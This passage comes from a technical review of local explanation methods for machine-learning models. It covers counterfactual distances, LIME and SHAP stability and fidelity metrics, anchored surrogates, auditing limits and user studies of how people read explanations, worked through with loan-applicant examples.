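4. Extend the search outwards to the next nearest such example, and continue until every remaining group has either joined a justified one or stopped growing. The groups that stop growing on their own are unjustified.

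The share of test instances with at least one unjustified group in the ball ranged from 29%, for a support vector machine on Boston house prices, to 81%, for a random forest on reoffending data. For the random forest, unjustified points made up an average of 27% of the other-class points in the ball. Laugel's thesis reports shares of up to 93%, on German credit data. A high share doesn't imply that a model has many pockets, because one pocket can lie near many instances.

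Laugel then took the instances for which at least a quarter of the other-class points were unjustified and checked where three methods ended up. The figures are averages over the five datasets in the thesis:

| Method | What it looks for | Distance from x | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres, first step only | The smallest Euclidean distance | 0.90 | 62% |
| HCLS | The most confident prediction within a set distance | 1.38 | 74% |
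| LORE-I, adapted from LORE | The fewest changed features | 1.46 | 92% |

The method that stayed closest to x landed in pockets most often. High confidence offered limited protection, since only 46% of HCLS's counterfactuals on the news data were justified. The rates depend on the set-up. On the reoffending data, the 2019 paper reports 94% for Growing Spheres, while the thesis, which splits the data differently, reports 70%.

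The test is also coarse when there are many features. The news data have 58 features, and with 10,000 random points in a 58-dimensional ball, the typical gap between neighbouring points is more than four fifths of the ball's radius. Links that long can jump over a strip of the opposite class, so the test may pass some counterfactuals that it should fail.

Justification is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Under the lender's points rule, all approved applications form one connected region, so a person with no income and 12 years of employment is a justified counterfactual as long as the lender has correctly approved at least one real applicant. For the same reason, a logistic regression never produces an unjustified counterfactual. An unjustified counterfactual still describes the model correctly, but an applicant who acts on it may be relying on a pocket that is an accident of training.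 In one of Laugel's examples, limiting the depth of the trees in a small random forest merged a pocket with the main region, so a retrained model might well treat the applicant differently.

### Other ways to define "near"

FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, measures distance along the data. It links training examples that lie close together and gives each link a cost:

cost = −log(density at the midpoint) × length

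The method finds the route with the smallest weighted length from x to a real example that has the desired class, a confident enough prediction and enough similar cases around it. A route of length 5 through a region with an estimated density of 0.5 has a weighted length of 3.5, while a single step of length 1 through a density of 0.01 has a weighted length of 4.6, so the example at the end of the longer route counts as nearer. Users can delete links that would require a change of sex or a fall in age.

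The paper's evidence for FACE consists of plots of a toy dataset and a sequence of digits that turns a zero into an eight. In the toy example, FACE found no counterfactual with strict settings, a good one with looser settings, and a bad one with still looser settings, so the user's choices matter as much as before. The route also runs through different people, and the existence of applicants at every income between 40,000 and 80,000 euros doesn't mean that one person can move from the bottom of that range to the top. *Follow the Herd* (2026) tries to address this problem by estimating how hard a change is from what people in a similar position became next, assuming that likely changes are easy. That assumption could fail for someone whose circumstances differ in ways the data don't record.

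Causal constraints change the advice in another way. If the applicant's income rises by 2,000 euros with each year of work, she gains seven points a year instead of five and needs to wait about 17 months instead of two years. If "years employed" means years with her current employer and she can get a raise only by changing jobs, her years fall to zero and she needs a raise of 20,000 euros instead of 10,000. Both original counterfactuals described the model correctly but were wrong about what she would have to do. Adding causal constraints requires knowing the causal relations, which is why Wachter and colleagues left them out.

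The lender could also give her several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend this, and *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes DiCE, a method that produces a varied set for one instance. A letter that offered her either 10,000 euros more or two more years would let her weigh the money against the years herself, which she can do better than anyone else. She would also be less likely to think that only one feature counts. With many features, though, the software still needs a rule for which options to show.

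Progress on these alternatives is hard to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually score counterfactuals by Manhattan, Euclidean or Gower distance. A method that uses a distance tailored to the data will score badly on these benchmarks even if its advice is better.

### Whether people agree with the distance

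*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 online workers saw refused loan applications, each with two ways to get approval. One option was nearer by plain Manhattan distance, with each feature divided by its range. The other was nearer after the researchers had weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change. Participants chose the first option in about 64% of cases, so the plain distance matched their choices more often than the weighted one did. The participants' own rankings differed widely, and one would rather move from a private employer to a government one than borrow less.

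In the main study, 41 people each made 25 such choices, from which the researchers estimated personal weights. In a second session, participants chose between pairs of options that the plain distance and their personal distance ranked differently. They picked the option that was nearer by their own weights 80.2% of the time. The plain distance therefore matched about 20% of choices here, compared with 64% in the pilot, but it was compared with a different alternative each time, so neither figure is a general rate of agreement between distance and preference.

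Many participants also had limits that no weighted sum can express. One did not expect their income to rise by more than 20% without a new job. For the applicant who earns 40,000 euros, such a limit rules out the counterfactual nearest by MAD, which requires an extra 10,000 euros, but would allow one that requires an extra 8,000 euros and about five more months of work. Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights into a model that predicted 27 of 32 choices, though they had derived it from the same participants. The participants were all imagining a refusal, so the study measures which changes they expected to find easy.

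Software could ask applicants for such preferences before it searches. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested this within a causal framework, using rankings or scores. It found that individual limits can reveal differences between social groups in how difficult and how plausible the recommended changes are. A single distance for everyone would hide these differences.

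A broader study found even less agreement. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Overall, the correlation between Manhattan distance and the combined rating was between −0.1 and 0.1. For mushrooms, distance and several other measures had clearly negative correlations with some of the ratings, while for obesity most correlations were positive. The researchers conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But on their scale 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", so the preferences are the opposite unless the researchers reversed the scores before the analysis.

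The weak overall correlation doesn't depend on that question, but it has other limits. One method generated all the counterfactuals, and it already favours points close to the original, which leaves less variation in distance to compare with the ratings. Participants judged whether explanations were accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying, but weren't asked whether a change was small or easy.

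*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found an advantage for near counterfactuals in a game called Alien Zoo, where only some plants affect success. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals performed better than players who saw more plausible ones, although they were no better at saying which plants mattered. The result supports using close counterfactuals to learn how a system responds. It has little bearing on which change a loan applicant would find easiest, because the game involves no changes like raising a salary or waiting several years.

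## Tests of fidelity and stability, and what they leave undecided

Most tests of local explanations measure either fidelity to the black box or stability, which is how little the explanation changes between runs or between similar inputs. Both kinds of test find real faults. But fidelity tests and many stability tests need a neighbourhood of their own, so an analyst who uses them to choose between distances, widths or sampling rules must make the same kind of choice to set up the test.

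### The evaluator's neighbourhood can pick the winner

The refused loan applicant has an income of 35,000 euros and debts of 10,000 euros. A surrogate fitted to debts within 1,000 euros of hers has a debt coefficient of 0, and one fitted to debts within 4,000 euros of hers has a debt coefficient of −0.028 per thousand euros. Both surrogates have the correct income coefficient. The table gives their typical (root-mean-square) errors, in points of the bank's score, on new samples from each range.

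| Debt coefficient | Error on debts within 1,000 euros | Error on debts within 4,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| −0.028 | 0.053 | 0.057 |

Each surrogate wins on the range used to fit it, so an evaluator who reported results for only one range would have decided the winner by choosing that range. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit and score surrogates on samples generated around the instance. This is a reasonable way to compare types of surrogate, but it can't show whether those samples suit a reader's question.

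For classifiers, a small test region can make the score meaningless. The bank refuses everyone within 1,500 euros of the applicant, so a surrogate that refuses all applicants agrees with the bank on every sample in that ball and scores 100%. A surrogate that lends to anyone with debts of 8,000 euros or less also scores 100%, as does one that lends only to people who earn less than 20,000 euros. The last surrogate has the wrong sign for income, but its coefficients don't affect the score as long as its boundary stays outside the ball.

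*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes the extreme case, a region that contains only x. Any surrogate that predicts the same class as the model at x then has no error, and the paper calls such explanations "obviously worthless". A region with one class can still be informative if the reader can see its boundaries. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, looks for a box around x in which the prediction hardly ever changes, and presents the box as the explanation. "The bank refuses everyone who earns less than 50,000 euros and owes more than 8,000" is a useful statement, even though the surrogate inside that box is a constant.

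### What R² can hide

For scores rather than classes, the usual measure of fidelity is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − average of f)²

R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. If f is constant on the test samples, the second sum is zero and R² is undefined. If f barely varies, tiny errors produce very low scores.

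Suppose an evaluator holds the applicant's debts fixed and varies her income evenly by up to 100 euros either way, so that her score moves by at most 0.001. A surrogate whose predictions are all 0.001 too high then has an R² of −2. If the evaluator varies her income by up to 30,000 euros instead, a surrogate whose predictions are all 0.05 too high has an R² of 0.92, although its error is fifty times larger. An average R² over many instances can therefore depend mostly on a few where the model is almost flat.

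A high R² also doesn't show that every coefficient is right. If incomes have a standard deviation of 25,000 euros and one applicant in four has low debts, independently of income, then income accounts for 89% of the variance in the bank's score. A surrogate that ignores debt therefore gets an R² of 0.89, even though debt would have decided this applicant's case.

### Agreement between repeated runs

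*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, of how well repeated LIME runs on the same input agree.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the features that each pair of runs selects. It divides the number of features the two runs share by the number each run selects, then averages over all pairs. If two runs select income and debt and a third selects income and age, the pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is about 0.67, which gives a VSI of 67.

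The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares coefficients across runs. Each run gives a 95% confidence interval for each feature's coefficient. The CSI is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals for a feature overlap, averaged over the features.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on loan records from several Italian financial institutions. They trained a model on 20 features and ran LIME ten times for one good payer, with seven features in each explanation. The runs agreed with one kernel width and penalty, but gave entirely different explanations for the same customer when both were badly chosen. The indices detected this instability.

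A high CSI is weaker evidence of stable coefficients than it seems. If the intervals reflect the noise correctly, two of them overlap 99.4% of the time, however noisy the coefficients are. Suppose a coefficient averages 0.01 across runs and has a standard error of 0.05. Its sign would differ in about 49% of pairs of runs, but the CSI would still be about 99. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues measured 99.39 for LIME's default settings, which is almost exactly what correct intervals would produce at any level of noise.

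A low CSI mostly indicates that the intervals are too narrow. The formula counts every sample LIME draws, including those with almost no weight. If the effective sample size is a hundredth of the number drawn, the intervals are ten times too narrow and about 22% of them overlap. The index is therefore good at detecting a kernel that gives meaningful weight to too few samples, but looking at the coefficients themselves is a better way to find out how much they vary.

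A more basic limit, which the inventors of the indices acknowledge, is that a stable LIME may still return "explanations not really close to the Machine Learning model".

### Agreement between similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the explanation of x with explanations of inputs near it. With E(x) for the list of feature scores, their measure is:

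L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

One measure of stability is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. A large value means some nearby input gets a very different explanation. In tests, LIME and Shapley-based explanations were stable for a simple linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. When slight noise was added to images of handwritten digits, the classifier's probabilities barely changed, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed dramatically.

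Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the measure's radius, ε, to 0.1, but the choice of radius can determine the result. In the example of LIME's income bins, the applicant's coefficient is −0.093 but would be −0.253 if she earned just under 34,000 euros. If the evaluator varies only her income, a radius of 500 euros gives L = 0, because every input falls in the same bin. A radius of 2,000 euros extends past the bin edge and gives an L of about 0.16 per thousand euros. They say that no single value of L is ideal and use L only to compare methods.

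LIME's random sampling can also inflate L. If the explanations from two runs on the same input differ by 0.01, comparing two inputs 0.001 apart can give a ratio of about 10 even if the change in input has no effect. An evaluator can avoid this by using the same random draws for both inputs.

A poor stability score may reflect an unstable black box rather than the explanation method. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proved a limit on how much Shapley-based scores can differ between nearby inputs, and the limit is proportional to how fast the model's output can change.

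Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on its purpose. A developer debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon may want an explanation more stable than the model. A refused applicant's needs are closer to the developer's, because the model's quirks may have caused her refusal.

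*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists three kinds of robustness: to changes in the input, in the model and in settings such as the kernel width. L measures only robustness to changes in the input, and repeating a run under identical conditions measures none of the three. An explanation can therefore score excellently on VSI, CSI and L even if its coefficients change sign when the analyst changes the kernel width.

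### Stable because it is global

The second lender from the earlier examples scores newer customers (X3 below zero) on their savings, X1, and everyone else on their repayment record, X2. The correct slopes for X1 and X2 are therefore 1 and 0 for newer customers, and 0 and 1 for everyone else. For a customer at x3 = −0.05, someone just past the cut-off is 0.05 away, so a correct explanation has an L of about 28. An explanation that gave every customer a slope of 0.5 for both features would have an L of 0, the best possible, but be wrong for all of them.

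Widening the neighbourhood moves an explanation from the first case towards the second. The table applies when the analyst draws samples around the customer with standard deviation σ and weights them equally.

| σ | X2 coefficient at x3 = −1 (correct value: 0) | Fastest change in that coefficient per unit of X3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold increase in the width makes the explanation ten times more stable by this measure, but less accurate for the customer. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved a general version of the stability result for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. The limit on how fast C-LIME's explanations can change is inversely proportional to the width, σ.

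Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a measure with the same weakness. Their regularity score is the average cosine similarity between a data point's explanation and those of its nearest real neighbours. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of coefficients, so a method that gave every point the same explanation would score a perfect 1.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found LIME less stable but more accurate than SHAP and a third method. It tested them on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough that the correct attributions are known.

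In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) use the trade-off to choose the kernel width. They found that R² tends to fall and the CSI to rise as the kernel widens, so the user sets an acceptable R² and the software searches for the largest width that still achieves it. They also recommend dropping LIME's penalty on large coefficients, because the black box's outputs contain no noise for it to smooth out.

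They tested the rule on a model that predicts the risk of death, using a medical dataset of 14,407 people and 79 features and requiring an R² of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but by only 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the same R² and was less stable. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

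Visani and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation becomes "increasingly more global" when the user accepts a lower R². The rule also assumes that R² keeps falling as the kernel widens, which isn't always true. Take f(x) = x³ − 3x again, with data that have mean 0 and variance 4. At x = 0 the true slope is −3. Without the penalty, widths of 0.84 and 3.46 both give an R² of 0.40, but the surrogate's slope is −1.2 at the first and +6 at the second. With a target of 0.40, OptiLIME's search would score the two widths equally. A target of 0.9 avoids the problem here, because only widths up to about 0.56 reach it, and at 0.56 the surrogate's slope is −2.1.

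*Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as still under discussion, and says that choosing a reasonable one is "difficult, if not impossible" when the shape of the decision surface is unclear. OptiLIME makes the choice repeatable, but the user has to choose a target R² instead of a width, and the method doesn't indicate which target suits the reader's question.

### Five measures on 32 datasets

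Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied several measures at once. They explained different types of model on 32 datasets with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes or replaces one feature at a time and records how the output changes. Their five measures were:

- **Faithfulness estimate:** whether the features with high scores are the ones that change the prediction when the evaluator alters them.
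- **Selectivity:** how the prediction responds as the evaluator replaces features with baseline values, starting with the most important.
- **Average and maximum sensitivity (two measures):** how much the explanation changes over 20 small changes to the input.
- **Complexity:** how evenly the explanation spreads importance over the features, measured by entropy.

One study compared explanations for inputs that every model classified correctly with explanations for inputs that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not always follow the models' accuracy, and seemed to depend more on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features. An accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee a good explanation, and a method's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another.

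The measures also favour explanations that answer some questions over others. Replacing the refused applicant's debt of 10,000 euros with a baseline of zero raises her score by 0.2. A test based on that replacement would penalise an explanation that gives debt a coefficient of 0, even though 0 is the correct slope. Feature ablation with the same baseline would do well because it makes the same comparison as the test.

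The complexity measure has the opposite bias in this case. An explanation that gives all the importance to income has an entropy of 0, the best possible, because it leaves out debt, the feature that would get her the loan. An explanation that divides the importance equally between income and debt has an entropy of 0.69.

### Requiring the surrogate to match the prediction

A surrogate can fit the neighbourhood well on average and still give the wrong score for x. For example, the surrogate with a debt coefficient of −0.028 predicts a score of 0.40 for the refused applicant, whose real score is 0.35. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) rule this out by requiring g(x) = f(x), which they call anchoring. They also limit the surrogate to k nonzero coefficients.

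The paper also defines the neighbourhood explicitly. Every feature is a yes/no statement, such as "income of at least 65,000". A sample's probability is proportional to exp(−c·h), where h is the number of features on which it differs from x. The user sets the concentration c, which the paper writes as σ, although a larger value means a smaller neighbourhood. Each feature keeps x's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), so on average half the features change at c = 0, 27% at c = 1 and 15% at c = 1.75.

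They then distinguish two kinds of error:

- **Fidelity error, F,** is the average squared difference between surrogate and black box over the whole neighbourhood, divided by 4.
- **Relevance error, R,** covers only the samples to which the surrogate gives the same output as x. It is the average squared difference between the black box's outputs for those samples and for x, also divided by 4.

For a classifier with outputs of −1 and +1, R is the share of those samples whose decision differs from x's. In the paper's example, an explanation attributes a loan approval to a high income and a low debt ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 means the model would refuse 2% of the people who match the applicant on both.

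For anchored surrogates, they proved that:

R ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k · F

The bound holds because the surrogate outputs f(x) for every sample to which it gives the same output as x, so the two errors are equal on those samples. They include every sample that matches x on all k selected features, and a random sample does so with a probability of at least (1 + e^(−c))^(−k). The average error in this group is therefore at most the overall average divided by that lower bound. With five features, that is 32 times the overall average at c = 0, 4.8 times at c = 1 and 1.3 times at c = 3. The bound does not work in reverse, since an explanation can have a low relevance error and a high fidelity error.

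Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with two anchored methods on neural networks for 16 datasets, using ten instances from each. The table covers five of the datasets and gives results for the anchored method that uses an exact solver. All surrogates have five coefficients, and c = 1.

| Dataset | F, LIME | F, anchored | R, LIME | R, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
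| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Adult (census) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Speed dating | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.196 |
| California housing | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

LIME had better fidelity on four of these five datasets but worse relevance on all five. Across all 16 datasets, its relevance error was higher on 15 and tied on one, with a median ratio of 1.3. Results varied widely between instances of the same dataset, so the consistency across datasets is better evidence than the result for any single dataset.

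When the researchers varied c from 0 to 1.75 on four datasets, LIME's relevance error stayed about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the anchored methods. Even with 100,000 samples, LIME had higher relevance errors on all four datasets than the anchored methods had with 100.

LIME's surrogate missed f(x) in all 160 tasks. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks it missed by more than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes. The size of the miss had a correlation of 0.92 with LIME's advantage in fidelity over the exact solver, which suggests that LIME fits the neighbourhood better by giving up accuracy at x.

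The paper also attributes LIME's relevance errors to the missing anchor, but the missing anchor can't be their direct cause. Adding a constant to LIME's surrogate would make it match f(x) without changing its relevance error, because the constant cancels out when the surrogate's outputs for x and a sample are compared. Anchoring more likely helps by changing which features the fit selects. The comparison also uses the measure that the anchored methods, unlike LIME, are designed to improve.

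Many of the samples also describe impossible inputs. The researchers split each numerical feature into four yes/no bins and changed the bins independently, so a sample can be in two income bins at once, or in none. At c = 1, only about 40% of samples have exactly one bin for a given feature. The California housing data have eight such features, so fewer than one sample in a thousand describes a possible house. Both errors for that dataset therefore mostly measure the neural network's behaviour on impossible inputs.

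Anchoring also does not prevent the one-class problem. A surrogate that puts the whole prediction in its constant and assigns 0 to every feature satisfies both requirements. If c is so large that nearly all samples have the same output as x, both of this surrogate's errors are close to zero.

### Auditing an explanation from outside

All these tests assume that the tester can query the black box freely. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a tester who can't, and who doesn't trust the company that supplies the explanations. A company that screens job applicants, for example, has a reason to supply explanations that make it look fair.

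In this framework, an auditor or a group of applicants pools a random sample of real cases. For each case they know the input, the decision and the explanation, which consists of a surrogate and the region where it is supposed to hold. They check whether each surrogate matches the decisions that other people in its region received.

Auditing a local explanation requires other people to be in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest share of the population that any region contains. Suppose a region covers a fifth of applicants on each of ten independent features. It contains about one applicant in ten million (0.2¹⁰), so the auditor needs about ten million cases to expect one other person in it.

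They also showed that accurate linear explanations can require regions this small. In their example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear surrogate in a ball either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

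The spheres are an artificial example, and the framework does not cover Shapley values, which have no region. The argument that regions are tiny in practice is more convincing for images than for LIME on tabular data. With 100 features, LIME's default neighbourhood is almost as wide as the dataset, so LIME is more likely to have a large error over a large region. LIME's output doesn't include the region, so an auditor with only that output could not begin the check.

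Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that local explanations are trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who could query the model could fill any stated region with artificial inputs, but would then have to decide which inputs are realistic enough to count. Even a successful audit would show only that the surrogates match the model, which the researchers consider necessary but not sufficient for trust.

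### Errors that pass every test

Tests can catch several faults in a local explanation:

| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Repeat the run and compare the coefficients |
| Poor fit | Measure the error on new samples from a stated region |
| Failure to match the prediction | Compare g(x) with f(x) |
| An answer to the wrong question | None of these |

Suppose the refused applicant asks whether repaying debt would get her the loan, and the bank sends her the surrogate with coefficients of 0.01 for income and 0 for debt. The surrogate matches the model's scores exactly within 1,000 euros of her position, including her own score of 0.35, so its R² is 1. Repeated runs give the same coefficients because a straight line fits every sample perfectly, and so would a run for an applicant whose debts differ from hers by 500 euros. Yet the debt coefficient of 0 wrongly implies that repaying 2,000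 euros would not help her get the loan.

Her question determines which test is relevant. If she could change her debts by up to 4,000 euros, the evaluator should use samples from that whole range. Over that range, the surrogate that ignores debt has a typical error of 0.100 and the best straight line 0.057, while a rule with a step at 8,000 euros would have no error.

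## How people read local explanations

People sometimes misread a local explanation because its neighbourhood is unstated, so they don't know which question it answers or where it stops applying. They also make errors because they tend to trust anything that looks like an analysis too much. These two kinds of error are easy to confuse. A study can separate them only by varying what readers learn about the neighbourhood, and few user studies do.

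### Over-trust among data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had set the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Five participants used Shapley values, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature.

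On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant wasn't sure why being 38 should raise income, but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with swapped feature names, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were just as confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation meant, while 54.6% didn't understand them at all. Many in this second group mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data.

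This study can't show that people misunderstand explanation methods because researchers never properly defined the problem, although Poyiadzi and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim. A GAM's chart displays the model's own terms, with no samples, distance or kernel, yet the study found over-trust with both tools. Knowing how the neighbourhood was chosen also wouldn't help someone who mistakes a Shapley value for a prediction. Experience seems to matter more, since people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

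### Generalising from single cases

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether non-experts overestimate what local explanations teach them about a whole model. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time. Each request came with a random forest's estimate of default risk, and colours showed the Shapley values of the seven features. Participants could also load other requests or invent their own. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online.

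Participants explored the explanations, described in writing how the model worked, and then answered eight questions about its predictions for new requests. During these tasks, they also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Self-rating after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
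| Share who lowered their rating between the two | 63% | 72% |
| Correct answers out of 8 (1.86 expected by chance) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

The online group had rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, so they ended up less confident than they began.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They often built general rules from fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that other features, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction and called the model illogical when it didn't. In both cases, they applied an explanation to cases it doesn't cover. Features interact in a random forest, so a Shapley value for one applicant may not hold for the next. But the task required people to generalise, so it doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted. Nobody took the prediction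 test without explanations, so the scores don't show whether the explanations helped.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested how well participants could predict the output of a detector of machine-written text before and after seeing explanations. Those who saw LIME explanations did 13.12% worse afterwards (p = 0.006), while the gains from SHAP and from Anchors, which gives if-then rules, were not statistically significant. Yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three.

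Readers may have applied a word's weight from one text to another where it didn't hold, but the experiment can't confirm this. Any uninformative explanation can do similar harm. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 242 people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. One group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas but were unrelated to the classifier. People shown these maps could be worse at predicting its decisions than people given no explanation.

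The LIME result is also a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask for opinions. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), for example, participants rated pairs of texts based on Shapley values. These ratings measure which explanations people like, and people may like a misleading one.

Recent prediction studies often concern language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates two tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is the better test for neighbourhood errors, because the person must judge whether the explanation still applies after the change.

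According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth found that a language model's own step-by-step reasoning was a much better guide to its behaviour on changed inputs than feature attributions put into words. Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human readers because studies with people are hard to scale. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both as judges in forward simulation. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can succeed without using the explanation, so their success is weak evidence of how people would read it.

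### When two explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Although 24 knew that the size of a LIME coefficient can't be compared with that of a Shapley value, 19 counted a different sign as a disagreement, and 18 counted a different order among the top features.

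Signs and rankings, like sizes, can legitimately differ between methods. For the refused loan applicant, the slope for income is +0.01 and the Shapley value is −0.12, and both are correct. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and concluded that only the first gave a reason to trust the prediction. If the two methods answered different questions, the explanations did not conflict. This is the closest these studies come to showing that readers mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

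The researchers also measured disagreement between six methods, four of which need a model's gradients. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the results, so random noise can't explain much of what they found. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several people, meaning the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions. On images, however, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

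In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the same network. When they thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in only 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
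- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%).

None of these reasons concerns the question the user wants to answer, even though participants had a summary of every method and links to the papers. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favours explanations that confirm what the user already believed about the model. One participant did mention the neighbourhood, and saw "no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally".

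The paper reports that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. That percentage comes from only 14 participants, those who had met disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

### Anchors: giving the reader the region

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tried to fix a fault in LIME, their earlier method. A LIME explanation doesn't show which inputs it applies to, a problem they call "unclear coverage". For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader could easily expect "not" to be positive in other reviews too, but it isn't in one that contains "not good".

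An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for the instance and nearly guarantees the prediction. For this review, the rule is that if a text contains both "not" and "bad", the model predicts a positive review. Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for samples z from D that satisfy A

coverage(A) = probability that a sample z from D satisfies A

D is the distribution of the perturbed samples. In the paper, a rule must have a precision of at least 0.95. The algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten best candidates at each step. It draws samples until there is 95% confidence that a rule meets the requirement. It then picks the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the requirement.

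The researchers compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted a model's output for new cases in four tasks, on people's income, reoffending, and questions about two photographs. They made predictions before seeing any explanation and again after seeing one, and in the first two tasks they did so again after a second explanation. They could always answer "I don't know".

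After one explanation, students given anchors were right in 93% to 100% of the cases they attempted, and students given LIME in 57.5% to 98.1%. For the first photograph, LIME raised the share of questions that students attempted from 39.8% to 71.5%, but their accuracy on those questions fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. One would expect this if people applied explanations outside the region where they hold. However, LIME did as well as anchors on reoffending after one explanation, and slightly better on income after two (89.9% against 87.4%).

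Accuracy on attempted cases leaves out the cases that students skipped. Multiplying the reported averages gives the approximate shares of all cases that they got right and wrong:

| Task | Explanations seen | LIME, right | LIME, wrong | Anchors, right | Anchors, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
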